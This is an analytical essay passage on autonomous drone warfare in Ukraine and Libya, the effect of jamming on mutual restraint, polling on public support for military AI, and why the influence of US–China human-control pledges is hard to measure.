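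In July 2024 an official at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters that most units hit their targets with piloted drones 30 to 50 percent of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent. He expected AI-guided drones to reach about 80 percent. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised success rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, hitting 100 targets takes about 670 piloted drones or about 130 with autonomous guidance.

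In most of this automation, a pilot still chooses the target and software steers the drone through the last stretch of its flight, which makes it a semi-autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms. According to Bondar, only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-guided, and people still chose their targets.

Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence reported in June 2025 that it ran on a Chinese-made minicomputer with a processor from the American company Nvidia, so an army can now build such a weapon from commercial parts.

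It is often hard to establish, even afterwards, whether a weapon attacked by itself. Just Security recounts a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone used in Libya's civil war. A 2021 UN report described drones that operated without a data link to an operator while attacking convoys and retreating fighters, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a person carries out the drone's precision strikes.

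Jamming creates a difficulty that reciprocal pledges do not address. In the worked example at the start, each side automated for fear that the other would. But a Ukrainian commander who loses the link to a weapon because of Russian jamming needs autonomy even if Russia keeps a person in charge of all its weapons. In the example, jamming lowers the value of mutual restraint. If that value falls from 10 to 9, a state must be 80 percent sure, instead of 67 percent, that its rival will show restraint before restraint is worthwhile. If it falls to 8, the value of automating alone, restraint is never the better choice, however honest the rival is.

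Technology can also relieve this pressure without removing the person. From 2024 both armies used drones that send video and receive commands through a thin trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot block. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but the pilot can watch the target until impact. Cables and better radios may help a government keep human approval in war more than a pledge signed by its enemy would.

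Both countries have reorganised their forces around drones. Ukraine established a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025.

### Whether the public cares what rivals do

Governments answer partly to public opinion, and researchers have tested whether public support for autonomous weapons depends on what adversaries do. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later helped to rewrite Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, reported experiments that varied what Americans were told about the weapons and the circumstances. People who learned that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more willing for the United States to develop them. Respondents also became much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

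A Brookings poll of 2,000 adult internet users in August 2018 gives an idea of the size of the effect. When asked whether the United States should develop AI for warfare, 30 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed. When asked to assume that adversaries were already doing so, 45 percent agreed, a rise of 15 points, and 25 percent disagreed. The same people answered both questions, so some may have changed their answer because the second question seemed to invite it.

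The results support the fear behind the race, but they don't show that a pledge would calm it. People who would believe that a rival is building a system may doubt its promise not to. To test reciprocity, researchers could randomly tell some respondents that China had promised to keep human control and others that inspectors had confirmed it was keeping that promise, then compare both groups with people who were told nothing. If only the promise confirmed by inspectors changed opinions, that would support the sceptics.

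The closest experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Respondents who read about the dangers of an AI arms race between the United States and China became less supportive of spending more on military AI. The study suggests that people can be persuaded to favour restraint, but it does not test whether a pledge would persuade them, because the text described a shared danger rather than a Chinese promise.

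Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024) that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons also depended heavily on whether they thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. Support may therefore grow if machines become visibly more accurate, even while rivals keep their promises. These studies measure the opinions of ordinary citizens, but a few officials with secret intelligence decide how a weapon works.

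### Why the record is hard to read

Officials have reasons not to credit a rival's promise even when it influences them. A politician who admitted to relying on China's word would face attacks at home, and a general who did so might reveal what American intelligence knows about Chinese forces. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that a promise had no effect. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the Lima statement eased the pressure. Suppose also that the chance of an official publicly saying so by now is 30 percent if it did and 5 percent if it did not. Hearing nothing then lowers the observer's estimate only from 50 percent to about 42. Silence could lower it much further only if officials were likely to talk.

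The pledges have also had little time to affect military programs. The weapons that China paraded in 2025 and the drones that the Pentagon is buying mostly began as projects before Lima. The Shenzhen understanding was two weeks old in early December 2026, too recent to have changed any budget.

No one can observe what the same governments would have done without the pledges. The Pentagon might have moved faster, or nothing might be different. Comparing areas that pledges cover with areas they don't would normally help, but the pledges between Washington and Beijing cover only nuclear decisions and, by Bessent's account, major operations. Neither government is known to have been automating decisions of either kind. Armed forces have automated fastest in drone warfare, which the pledges between the two powers don't cover, so the growth of drone forces is not evidence that a pledge failed.

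The criticism that still holds despite these doubts concerns the June memorandum's charge against competitors. Someone in the White House either did not know of China's promise in Lima, did not believe it, or thought it too narrow to matter.

Each yearly review that the memorandum ordered will let outsiders check whether a rival's pledge has affected American rules for conventional weapons. If the reviews keep to schedule, the next is due around September 2027, a month before the Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to begin operating. If the American rules then tied any limit to Chinese restraint, even as a condition for keeping that limit, it would be the first public sign of such an effect.
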